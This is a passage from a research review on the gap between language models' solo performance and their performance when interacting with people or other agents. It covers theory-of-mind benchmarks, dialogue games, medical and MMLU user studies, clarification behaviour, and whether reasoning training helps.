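The low judgement scores may partly reflect how the questions are designed. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer about awareness is always no, and the right judgement is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tends to answer negatively would do well on awareness and badly on judgement without understanding either. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. A tendency to answer negatively can't explain the behaviour scores,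 because those questions offer a choice between two actions.

### Forecasting a conversation

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by using real conversations, drawn from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In one task, a model reads a passage and picks the description that best fits a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, feelings, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the other, it gets correct descriptions of all six but not the conversation, and picks which of four continuations came next. Guessing would score 25% on either task. The table averages the results for the three kinds of dialogue.

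| Model | Inferring a state | Forecasting from states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 68.0% | 6.1% |

GPT-5 drops by 79 points and Gemini 3 Pro by only 15. Both can reason before answering, so a reasoning mode is evidently not enough to remove the drop.

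Scores this far below chance mean that something about the wrong answers leads the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those answers to resemble the right one, so the models may favor text that sounds like a language model wrote it. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's average rose to 83%. But that result doesn't confirm the explanation, because the change also lets a model pick the right answer by topic.

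The task is also hard for people. Professional checkers often had trouble recognising the right continuation, and only 523 of the 1,000 forecasting questions passed their review. Yadav and colleagues defend the remaining questions as unambiguous because a professional counsellor got 20 out of 20 right. One of the researchers got 80% on the same 20, as did Gemini 3 Pro. These questions all came from one kind of dialogue, so the counsellor's score is weak evidence that the whole test is unambiguous.

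In a real conversation, a model can also use what has already been said. When Yadav and colleagues restored this context for 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 27.9% to 65.0%, so much of its difficulty came from the missing context. GPT-5 still scored only 22.5%. It has some problem with these questions that context doesn't fix, whether in forecasting people or in resisting GPT-4o's wrong answers.

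Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning helped weaker models. On the counselling questions, Mistral Small's score rose from 5.9% to 60.0% when it could read Gemini's chain of thought, but only to 7.0% with GPT-5's. The researchers take this as evidence that Gemini has a method other models can use. They had hidden the option letters, but Gemini's chain of thought still ruled out options one by one, so Mistral may just have copied its conclusion. GPT-5's chains of thought usually led to the wrong answer, so copying their conclusions would also give a low score.

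### Dialogue games and cognitive tests

Dialogue games can test prediction and action together. In Taboo, one player has to get another to say a word, such as "train", without using it or forbidden words like "station" and "track". A good clue depends on how the partner will interpret it, and after a wrong guess the next clue should correct the misunderstanding. Taboo is one of the games in clembench, a benchmark in which a program passes messages between the players and enforces the rules. In another game, Private/Shared, a customer gives details to a service agent and, after each turn, answers questions about what the agent already knows.

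The overall clembench score is

score = quality × share of games played to the end,

where quality runs from 0 to 100 and covers only games in which the model kept to the rules. A model that averages 80 but breaks the rules in half its games scores 40. This makes sense for a model that has to work with others, but a low score could mean either poor clues or a habit of ignoring the required format.

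In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models on these games, on two large question-and-answer benchmarks (MMLU and BBH), and on tests of individual mental abilities. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored almost the same on the benchmarks but very differently on several games. (They describe the clembench score as a ratio, but dividing would reward a model for abandoning games, so they presumably multiplied.)

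To see which abilities correlate with success, they used Kendall's tau, which compares how two tests rank every pair of models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games. Planning correlated more strongly with benchmarks, and theory of mind with games. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. For emotional intelligence, tau was 0.98 with Private/Shared but only 0.36 with MMLU.

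The detailed results give less support to the idea that games measure social skill. The theory of mind test was SimpleToM's awareness question, which had a tau of only 0.33 with Private/Shared, the game most directly about what a partner knows. SimpleToM's behaviour and judgement questions should be closer to what a player needs, but their tau was 0 with Taboo and at most 0.4 with any game in the analysis.

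Even the strong correlations can't show which abilities a model uses when it plays. The eight models give only 28 pairs and come from four families, so one family that trains well on both dialogue and emotional language could produce a correlation by itself. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, which could have the same effect. Instruction following correlated with every game analysed (tau of 0.62 to 0.76), which is unsurprising because breaking the rules lowers the score. Stronger evidence would come from improving one ability and checking whether play improves, or from training on the games and checking which abilities change.

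The eight models all date from 2024 and answered without a chain of thought, so the pattern may not hold for current models. For example, the correlation could weaken if step-by-step reasoning helps models more with logic tests than with giving clues to a partner.

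## People working with models

Most tests of interaction use programs or other models as partners. Human partners may leave out a symptom without realising it matters, or get good advice and not follow it. When a person and a model reach a wrong answer together, the cause can be the person, the model, or the exchange between them, as when the person leaves out a detail and the model doesn't ask for it. Studies with people vary in how well they can distinguish these causes.

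### A trial with medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, which ran from August to October 2024. Each person got up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

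The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain it. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the doctors' list.

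The models also answered the same questions alone, with the full text of each scenario. In a further test, GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

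Averaged over the three models, people working with a model scored at least 60 points (64%) lower than the models alone at naming conditions, and at least 12 points (21%) lower at choosing a response. The control group chose the best response about as often as people with a model did, and had 1.76 times their odds of success at naming conditions.

The gap for conditions may be overstated. An answer counted as correct if it included one match, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, but the models could name more. The gap for the choice of response doesn't have this problem, because participants and models both had to pick one option.

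Doctors have also gained little from working with models. Bean and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. Brodeur and colleagues found that doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and that both groups did worse than the model alone. A lack of medical knowledge can't be the only reason people gain so little from these models.

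### Where the information was lost

In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they worked alone, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The larger drop was therefore between the conversations and the final answers.

Users were partly responsible for the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. But patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask about them. If the model could have asked for the missing details and didn't, their omission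 was also a failure of the interaction.

Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was the right advice because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but only one of the two users had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. If that detail explains the different advice, the model could have learned it from the other user by asking one question.

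Other errors came from the model. In one conversation, it recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, it started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more details.

The second loss happened after the model had already named a relevant condition, but it is better described as a failure of the exchange than as the users' fault, because users had no good way to recognise the right answer. Someone who could reliably do so would hardly need the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

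The trial doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It randomly assigned people to use a model or their usual sources, but it didn't test whether results would change if users said more or the model asked better questions. The account of what users left out is based on 30 conversations. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain might describe it differently. The models all date from 2024, so people may do better with current ones.

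### Simulated patients

The simulated patients had the same scenarios and consulted the same three models, in 300 conversations. At naming conditions, they scored about 34 points below the models alone, little more than half the gap with people. At choosing a response, there was no such gap, as they scored 57.3% and the models alone averaged 56.3%. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have concluded that conversation did not harm the choice of response.

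Simulated patients also failed on different scenarios than people did. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did, while people's choices varied much more. The simulated scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would respond to correctly and did not predict which conditions people would identify. The prompt included instructions to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, but nothing that would make the simulated patient forget a symptom or misjudge its importance.

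Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did with a model. For the same conditions, a model sometimes scored above 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20%.

### Benchmark questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people alone, models alone and the two together on the same 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the main study, 650 participants in the US answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They earned an extra ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers did not let them copy and paste the questions, to imitate someone who has a question in mind and must put it into words. Each model also answered every question 50 times alone.

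The table shows the results for people who went straight to the chatbot. A negative gap means the model did better with a person than alone.

| Model and subject | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 7 | 7% |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 15 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 21 | 29% |
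| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 13 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | −7 | −10% |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 88% | 86% | 2 | 2% |
| Llama, high school maths | 45% | 64% | 62% | 2 | 3% |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 41% | 46% | −5 | −12% |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 62% | 67% | −5 | −8% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 49% | 72% | −23 | −47% |

When people used the models, GPT-4o's scores fell in maths and physics, while Llama's fell very little and sometimes rose. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, but only 9 when people used them. A weaker model makes more mistakes that people can catch, which partly offsets the points lost in conversation.

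In three rows, the pair did better than both the person alone and the model alone, but in none of them was the improvement over both statistically reliable. The strongest case comes from a second version of the study, in which people tried each question on their own before using the chatbot. With Llama, these people scored 73% on physics, compared with 62% for the model alone, but even this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

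The size of the gap also depends on how the model answers when it works alone. In the table, its answers could be any length. Many benchmarks accept only a letter, and in that format GPT-4o scored about 50% on high school maths instead of 85%. Compared with that lower score, working with people would seem to improve the model's result by 20 points. A single letter leaves no room for working, so this is a clear case of a model not using its reasoning even without a partner.

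To find out how conversations went wrong, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 in which people used GPT-4o's help but still got wrong a question that it always answered correctly alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69%, the user's opening message did not closely reword the question, and users often left out something essential.

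Most of these failures therefore happened before the model had given a right answer. In the medical trial, more than half of the loss came afterwards. One likely reason is that a maths problem has one answer, while the user has to choose among several possible explanations for a set of symptoms.

A user's wording can also help. Chang and colleagues found questions that a model almost never got right alone but that people answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of these conversations, the model itself gave the right answer. Overall, chatbots helped more often than they hurt. People who tried a question before consulting the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

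The researchers also trained a simulated user on these conversations. Before training, it greatly overestimated how well people would do, much as the simulated patients did. Training raised the correlation between its accuracy and people's across questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's accuracy when working alone already correlated with people's at 0.61, so the simulated user added little for that model.

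### Deciding who should move

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with human partners. The partners were four of the paper's authors, who played 480 short games.

The model and the person each control a figure in a small maze, and they succeed if either figure reaches the target within ten turns. Only one figure moves each turn, and the model decides which. It can move its own figure, suggest a direction for the person to move, or let the person choose the direction. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure. The person starts two steps closer to the target than the model, two steps further away, or at the same distance, depending on the game.

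| Model | Solved alone | First move to person, equal distance | First move to person, person closer | Solved together, equal distance | Solved together, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 55% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 45% |

The three strong models gave the person the first move mainly when that would save time. Command R, a 2024 model that could rarely solve the maze alone, gave the person the first move slightly more often when doing so brought no advantage. It still benefited from having a partner, since its success rate doubled when the person started closer. The study has no scores for people alone, so it can't show whether the pair also did better than the person would have alone.

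These results suggest that a model that reasons well alone can also recognise when its partner is better placed. But the study included only four models and four players, who were also the researchers, and the game demands little interaction. The model can see both figures and every wall, so it never has to ask for information or interpret a vague request. To choose who should move, it only has to compare the lengths of two routes, which is the same kind of problem it solves alone.

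### How often models ask

Logs of real conversations show what people bring to a model on their own, whereas in experiments researchers choose the problems. The logs rarely include a known correct answer to compare against, so researchers can't use them to measure an interaction gap, but the logs do show who asks questions and who corrects misunderstandings.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the turns in WildChat and Bing Chat, two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. For comparison, they labelled MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. They report that models are three times less likely than people to clarify something and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question.

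Both ratios compare the model with the user it is talking to, who has a different role. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. But human assistants in MultiWOZ also did so in only 2%, so the low rate doesn't by itself show that models ask too rarely. The difference in follow-up questions is stronger evidence, because users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did.

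Users also corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. This fits the idea that models guess and cover several possibilities where a person would check. However, Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the collections are hard to compare directly because they involve different tasks.

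Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had too. One failed repair may lead to another, but some requests are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages. When a message called for a question, the models asked the right kind about 2% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 25.3% overall, the same as GPT-4o and below chance. But the researchers decided which messages called for a question by predicting what the user would do next and keeping the correct predictions. A user who says more after an answer may not have wanted a question first. Like ClarifyMT-Bench, RIFTS counts some requests as needing clarification when a short answer would do, such as "What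 causes tailbone pain?"

### How often requests leave something out

Whether models ask too few clarifying questions depends on how often people leave out something important. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) estimated that more than 23% of 600 English messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, were severely underspecified. For example, one user wanted parking near 72nd Street but didn't name the city. If that estimate is roughly right, models that ask for clarification in 2% of their turns probably ask too rarely. However, the two figures come from different collections, and the 23% relies on a language model's classifications.

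*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) studied three junior researchers who spent two weeks using a research agent, a model that searches for documents and writes a report with citations. The researchers reworded 203 of their questions after seeing an answer, and 176 of the new versions (87%) added information that the first had lacked. This information included limits such as the place or period of interest (45% of the 176), the precise technical term (37%), and what the researcher wanted from the answer (33%). The 87% can't be applied to all questions, because the sample contains only those the researchers chose to reword.

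Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents, one of which was GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents' reports covered less of what the complete question asked for, particularly when the limits or technical terms were missing, but the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. Most often, the agent showed no sign of noticing the omission, so a user could easily get a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question.

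Much of this drop occurred because the agents lacked details they could not have known, but they were responsible for not asking for them. A user who doesn't know the technical term can't be expected to supply it unprompted, and may not realise from a long, well-cited report that the agent misunderstood the question.

Some agents stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, their reports lost more than those of agents that hadn't noticed a gap in the question. Stating an assumption probably didn't cause the extra loss, since agents may be more likely to notice a gap when the question is especially unclear.

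### A patient's later questions

People also ask follow-up questions. For *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations with such questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 conversations, one message at a time, and kept each model's earlier replies in the context. GPT-4o then compared every reply with the health professional's. A reply scored 100 if it agreed on everything important, 50 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong.

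| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after professionals' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

GPT-5's average fell by 16 points between the first question and the third, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25. The third question differs from the first and may be harder, so these drops are not interaction gaps.

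To check whether the models' earlier mistakes were misleading them, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with those of the professionals. This raised Claude Haiku's score a little, made no clear difference to Gemini's, and lowered the other three models' scores (last column). Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder questions.

The test supports the conclusion that the models' earlier mistakes did not cause most of the decline. It can't show that the later questions are harder, because the models still had to follow a conversation, and trouble doing so could cause the same decline. To separate these two explanations, the researchers would have to rewrite each later question so that it makes sense on its own and ask it in a single message.

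Seeing the professionals' replies may also have changed how the models wrote. Those replies averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's, and the scoring penalised replies that left out safety advice. A model that copied the professionals' brevity could therefore lose points even if it understood the patient just as well.

No patient in this study reacted to a model either. Patients wrote their later questions in response to a health professional, who may have given different advice, so some of those questions fit the models' replies badly. The study can't detect cases where a patient misunderstands a model's advice or would have mentioned an important symptom if the model had asked.

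GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a right one. Munnangi and Savage describe this as one error leading to the next, but some patients' problems are harder throughout, which could also produce this pattern. If earlier errors were the main cause, the professionals' replies should have helped GPT-5, but with them its score on the third question fell by 9 points.

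## Whether reasoning training helps in interaction

Developers train reasoning models mostly on problems the model solves alone. That training can help in conversation only if what the model learns carries over to a setting it never practised in.

### Training on checkable answers

One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program rewards each attempt, usually with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt's *advantage* measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

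*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i*, and mean(*r*) and sd(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model gets the snowball problem with all its facts and answers it four times: three hours, five hours, three hours and four hours. Only five hours is right, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the second attempt and less likely to repeat the others. If all four attempts had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

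This objective doesn't involve a partner. The problem contains every necessary fact, so the model has nothing to ask, and the attempt ends with the answer, so an early guess can't cause problems on a later turn. An attempt that ended with "Do any of the snowballs melt?" would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer, whereas a guess would sometimes earn 1. This training could discourage useful questions. But developers also train models on conversations and tool use, so a finished model doesn't reflect this objective alone.

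The opposing argument is that reasoning could help in interaction even though nobody trained the model for it, because a chain of thought can be about anything. Before it replies, a model could work out what the user has left out, what its partner can see, or what to say over the next few turns. A habit of checking assumptions, learned on mathematics, might also extend to assumptions about other people.

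### Negotiation games

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, tested this by having two copies of a model negotiate with reasoning on or off. In Deal or No Deal, the players divide items that each values differently, and both get nothing if their final proposals clash. In Clean Up, the players must make their grids of letters match, though each sees only its own. In Air Balloon Survival, they must agree on which items to keep without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers ran all 103 games in English, German and Italian. The scores below are clembench scores, which combine quality with keeping to the rules, averaged over the three types of game and three languages.

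| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 61.1 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.5 | 61.4 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 86.6 | 62.6 | +24.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 15.2 | 10.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3 80B (two versions) | 75.0 | 19.0 | +56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (two versions) | 15.1 | 35.7 | −20.6 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 cost almost four times as much according to the paper's results, but almost five times as much according to its abstract, which reports an increase of nearly 400%.

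The largest gain and the only loss both come from comparing two separately trained models, so they may reflect other differences in training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. In its test of a trait it calls "warm restraint", reasoning seemed to do serious harm when the researchers compared separate reasoning and chat models. When they compared each of 11 models with reasoning on and off, reasoning made none significantly worse and three better.

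GPT-5's and Claude's gains in negotiation also came mainly from different games. Averaged over the three languages, GPT-5 gained 55 points in Deal or No Deal and 15 in the balloon game. Claude gained 56 in the balloon game and only 8 in each of the others. Players in the balloon game have to find the most valuable set of items under the weight limit, which would be hard even without a partner. Much of Claude's improvement may therefore come from better solo reasoning.

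Hakimov and colleagues didn't measure solo scores, so their results show that interactive scores were higher with reasoning, but not whether the gap was smaller. If reasoning raised a model's solo score from 60 to 95 and its interactive score from 40 to 70, the gap would grow from 20 points to 25 even though the model played better.

The researchers did find some sign that models think about their partners. GPT-5 labelled whether each chain of thought from 309 games showed awareness of the model's own role and of the other player. Of the games where most chains of thought showed this awareness, 60% scored above 50 for quality, compared with 33% of the rest. They call this awareness a prerequisite for consistently high scores, but the finding is only a correlation, and 23 games scored above 50 without much awareness.

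### Following another line of thought

In a joint task, a model also has to judge its partner's contributions. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested two parts of this ability in 15 open-weight reasoning models.

The first test measures recovery from a distraction. The researchers took a problem the model could solve, cut off its chain of thought partway through, and inserted the start of a chain of thought the same model had generated for a different problem. The model then had to disregard the irrelevant text and return to the original problem.

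The 15 models recovered an average of 74.9% of the time on maths problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, and 59.1% of the time on coding problems. On maths problems chosen separately for each model, which didn't have to be easy enough for all 15, the average was only about 54%.

Models that were better at solving problems alone did not recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the maths benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

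Distractions did the most harm when inserted at the start, before the model had restated the problem. When the researchers left the model's opening paragraph in place, recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Many failures may therefore come from losing track of the question, which is closer to context burden than to a lack of interactive skill. The inserted text also carried no label, so the model had reason to treat it as its own thinking, whereas a partner's message in a conversation is marked as someone else's.

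The second test measures whether a model can build on a stronger model's correct reasoning. Li and Goyal chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its chain of thought with part of the stronger model's reasoning. On the maths problems that all ten tested models solved this rarely, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. On problems chosen for each model separately, the models solved 26.7% on average, but 18.6% of the excerpts already contained the answer, which models sometimes rejected.

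### Which training choices matter

To find out where poor recovery comes from, Li and Goyal then fine-tuned small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on correct solutions written by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. All three groups reached similar benchmark scores, but the models trained on AM-Thinking's solutions recovered significantly less often. They had picked up this weakness from their teacher even though the solutions they learned from were all correct.

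Reinforcement learning removed it. Li and Goyal further trained the models that had learned from AM-Thinking, using the group-relative method and rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Recovery rose by 15.3 to 28.9 percentage points, while benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6. They suggest that fine-tuning shows a model only successful solutions, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them.

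This is the best evidence here for the opposing argument, because training without a partner improved an ability that models need when working with one. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that ability. AM-Thinking-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning, on 54,000 maths and coding problems, and it was among the worst at recovering.

The amount of training data also mattered. Some developers fine-tune on a few hundred carefully selected solutions. Models trained this way did not always recover badly, but their recovery varied widely between stages of training with almost the same benchmark scores. A developer who chose a version by its benchmark score could easily pick one that recovered badly.

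### Conversations inside a chain of thought

The text that reasoning models produce often reads like a conversation between several people. It contains questions and answers, objections such as "Wait, that can't be right", and resolutions of those disagreements. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. Adjusting for text length, they found that R1's chains of thought were 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain a question followed by its answer and 21.3 percentage points more likely to contain a shift in perspective.

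These exchanges seem to help. Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller version of R1 that corresponds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Strengthening it raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, basing 90% of the reward on the answer and 10% on the format. Self-questioning and disagreement became more common even though nothing rewarded them directly.

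None of this shows that a model can work well with a real partner. Every voice in a chain of thought has read the same context, so no voice holds a fact that the others lack. If one asks whether the snowballs melt, another can only guess. If two voices read a coordinate differently, the model has both readings in its context, and no voice can leave, refuse to answer or act on a misunderstanding. Each problem also went to a single model in one message. The findings suggest that a model can produce the form of a useful exchange, but it still has to recognise when somebody else has the answer.

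### Switching reasoning on and off in 2026

Most newer comparisons find that reasoning raises interactive scores. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B did better on most dialogue benchmarks with reasoning, though they wrote 3.7 and 5.5 times as much, respectively. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that reducing reasoning lowered two models' scores for both coordination and basic progress in the game, so part of the benefit of reasoning was probably not social.

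The benefit depends on what the conversation requires. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, a test of long Chinese dialogues, reasoning raised five models' scores by an average of 20.5 points on picking out the right object from a complicated description, but by only 0.9 points on holding back when the conditions for acting had not been met. In one dialogue testing the second skill, a company may quarantine a batch of medicine only after a formal trigger, such as a signed order. The user asks for a full quarantine plan without any such trigger, and models tend to write one. Answering before the user has supplied all the facts is a similar mistake.

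The timing of the reasoning also matters. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models serve simulated customers with reasoning on for every turn, for the first two turns only, or not at all.

| Model and task | Never | First two turns | Every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, shopping | 28.6% | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, shopping | 34.7% | 40.5% | 38.4% |
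| Qwen3 14B, flights | 19.6% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, flights | 13.6% | 28.0% | 36.4% |

Reasoning on every turn always beat no reasoning, but on shopping tasks it did worse than reasoning only at the start. Liang and colleagues also switched reasoning on whenever the model's internal activity suggested it was going wrong. They report that this raised average success from 24.1% to 39.6%, compared with about 35% for reasoning on every turn. The 39.6% figure is based on the better of two switching rules for each row of their results table, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works.

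These results are more favourable than those for the private notes in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, perhaps because those notes were not very good. When Li and colleagues added material from a failed run's notes to the reply, it corrected the next action in 6.5% of cases, hardly more than making the reply wordier. Adding material from a successful run's notes corrected it in 16.4%. The notes from failed runs apparently often lacked the information the customer needed, so the problem was not simply that the model left it out of the reply.

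More reasoning can hurt performance when partners have to coordinate without first agreeing on a method. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini did worse with unfamiliar partners when they reasoned more, because they were more likely to invent a convention and assume the partner shared it. Three stronger models improved. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never revealing the hidden information in one game to revealing it 74% of the time.

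*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in games where players have to pick the same option without talking. Most people would choose 2000 from a list where all the other years were in the late 1980s. After long reasoning, and with a prompt about culture, GPT-OSS 120B often picked a year because Nottingham Forest had won the English football league that year, which a partner is unlikely to think of.

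Prompting an ordinary model to reason can also make it less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 93.1 percentage points less often in a game about trust when it wrote out its reasoning, although it cooperated fully in some simpler games with or without doing so.

Long inputs may also reduce the benefit. In *Reasoning Shift*, adding a long stretch of text shortened Qwen3.5 27B's chains of thought on maths problems by 53%, but shortened its answers by only 19% when reasoning was off.

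### Higher scores and smaller gaps

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether reasoning narrows the gap in current models. In each of its 240 tasks, a model works in a small team with a scripted teammate who causes a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact. The researchers score a model only on tasks it has solved alone, so its solo score is 100% by design and any drop in the team counts towards the gap.

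Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6 at the lightest reasoning setting and 82.2 at high effort, the best result of all, which narrowed its gap from about 23 points to 18. Of six models tested at both settings, five gained 2.7 to 5.7 points at high effort and one lost 3.7. All six got worse at handling conflict, in which a teammate demands a bigger share and threatens to leave. A model earns half marks there if it holds firm without reaching the best deal, so a lower score could mean that it gave in more often.

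The other experiments that measured a gap don't agree on whether reasoning makes it smaller:

- In sharded conversations, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as large a share of their solo scores as other models did.
- In the mazes, two copies of GPT-5 had almost no gap, but two copies of o3 solved only 66%.
- Sun and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models, which differ in much more than reasoning.

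The tests of clarification gave mixed results for reasoning models, but they measured how well models ask, not a gap.

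## Training models on interaction itself

Training can help identify what causes the gap. If practising conversations raises a model's interactive score while its solo score stays the same, the model was missing something learnable that is separate from solving the problem. If both scores rise, the practice may just have made the model better at the problems. *Found in Conversation* already showed that training can nearly close the gap in fairly small models. Other studies use different methods, and some measured solo scores before and after training. Most of these studies train open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the same practice may help the leading models less.

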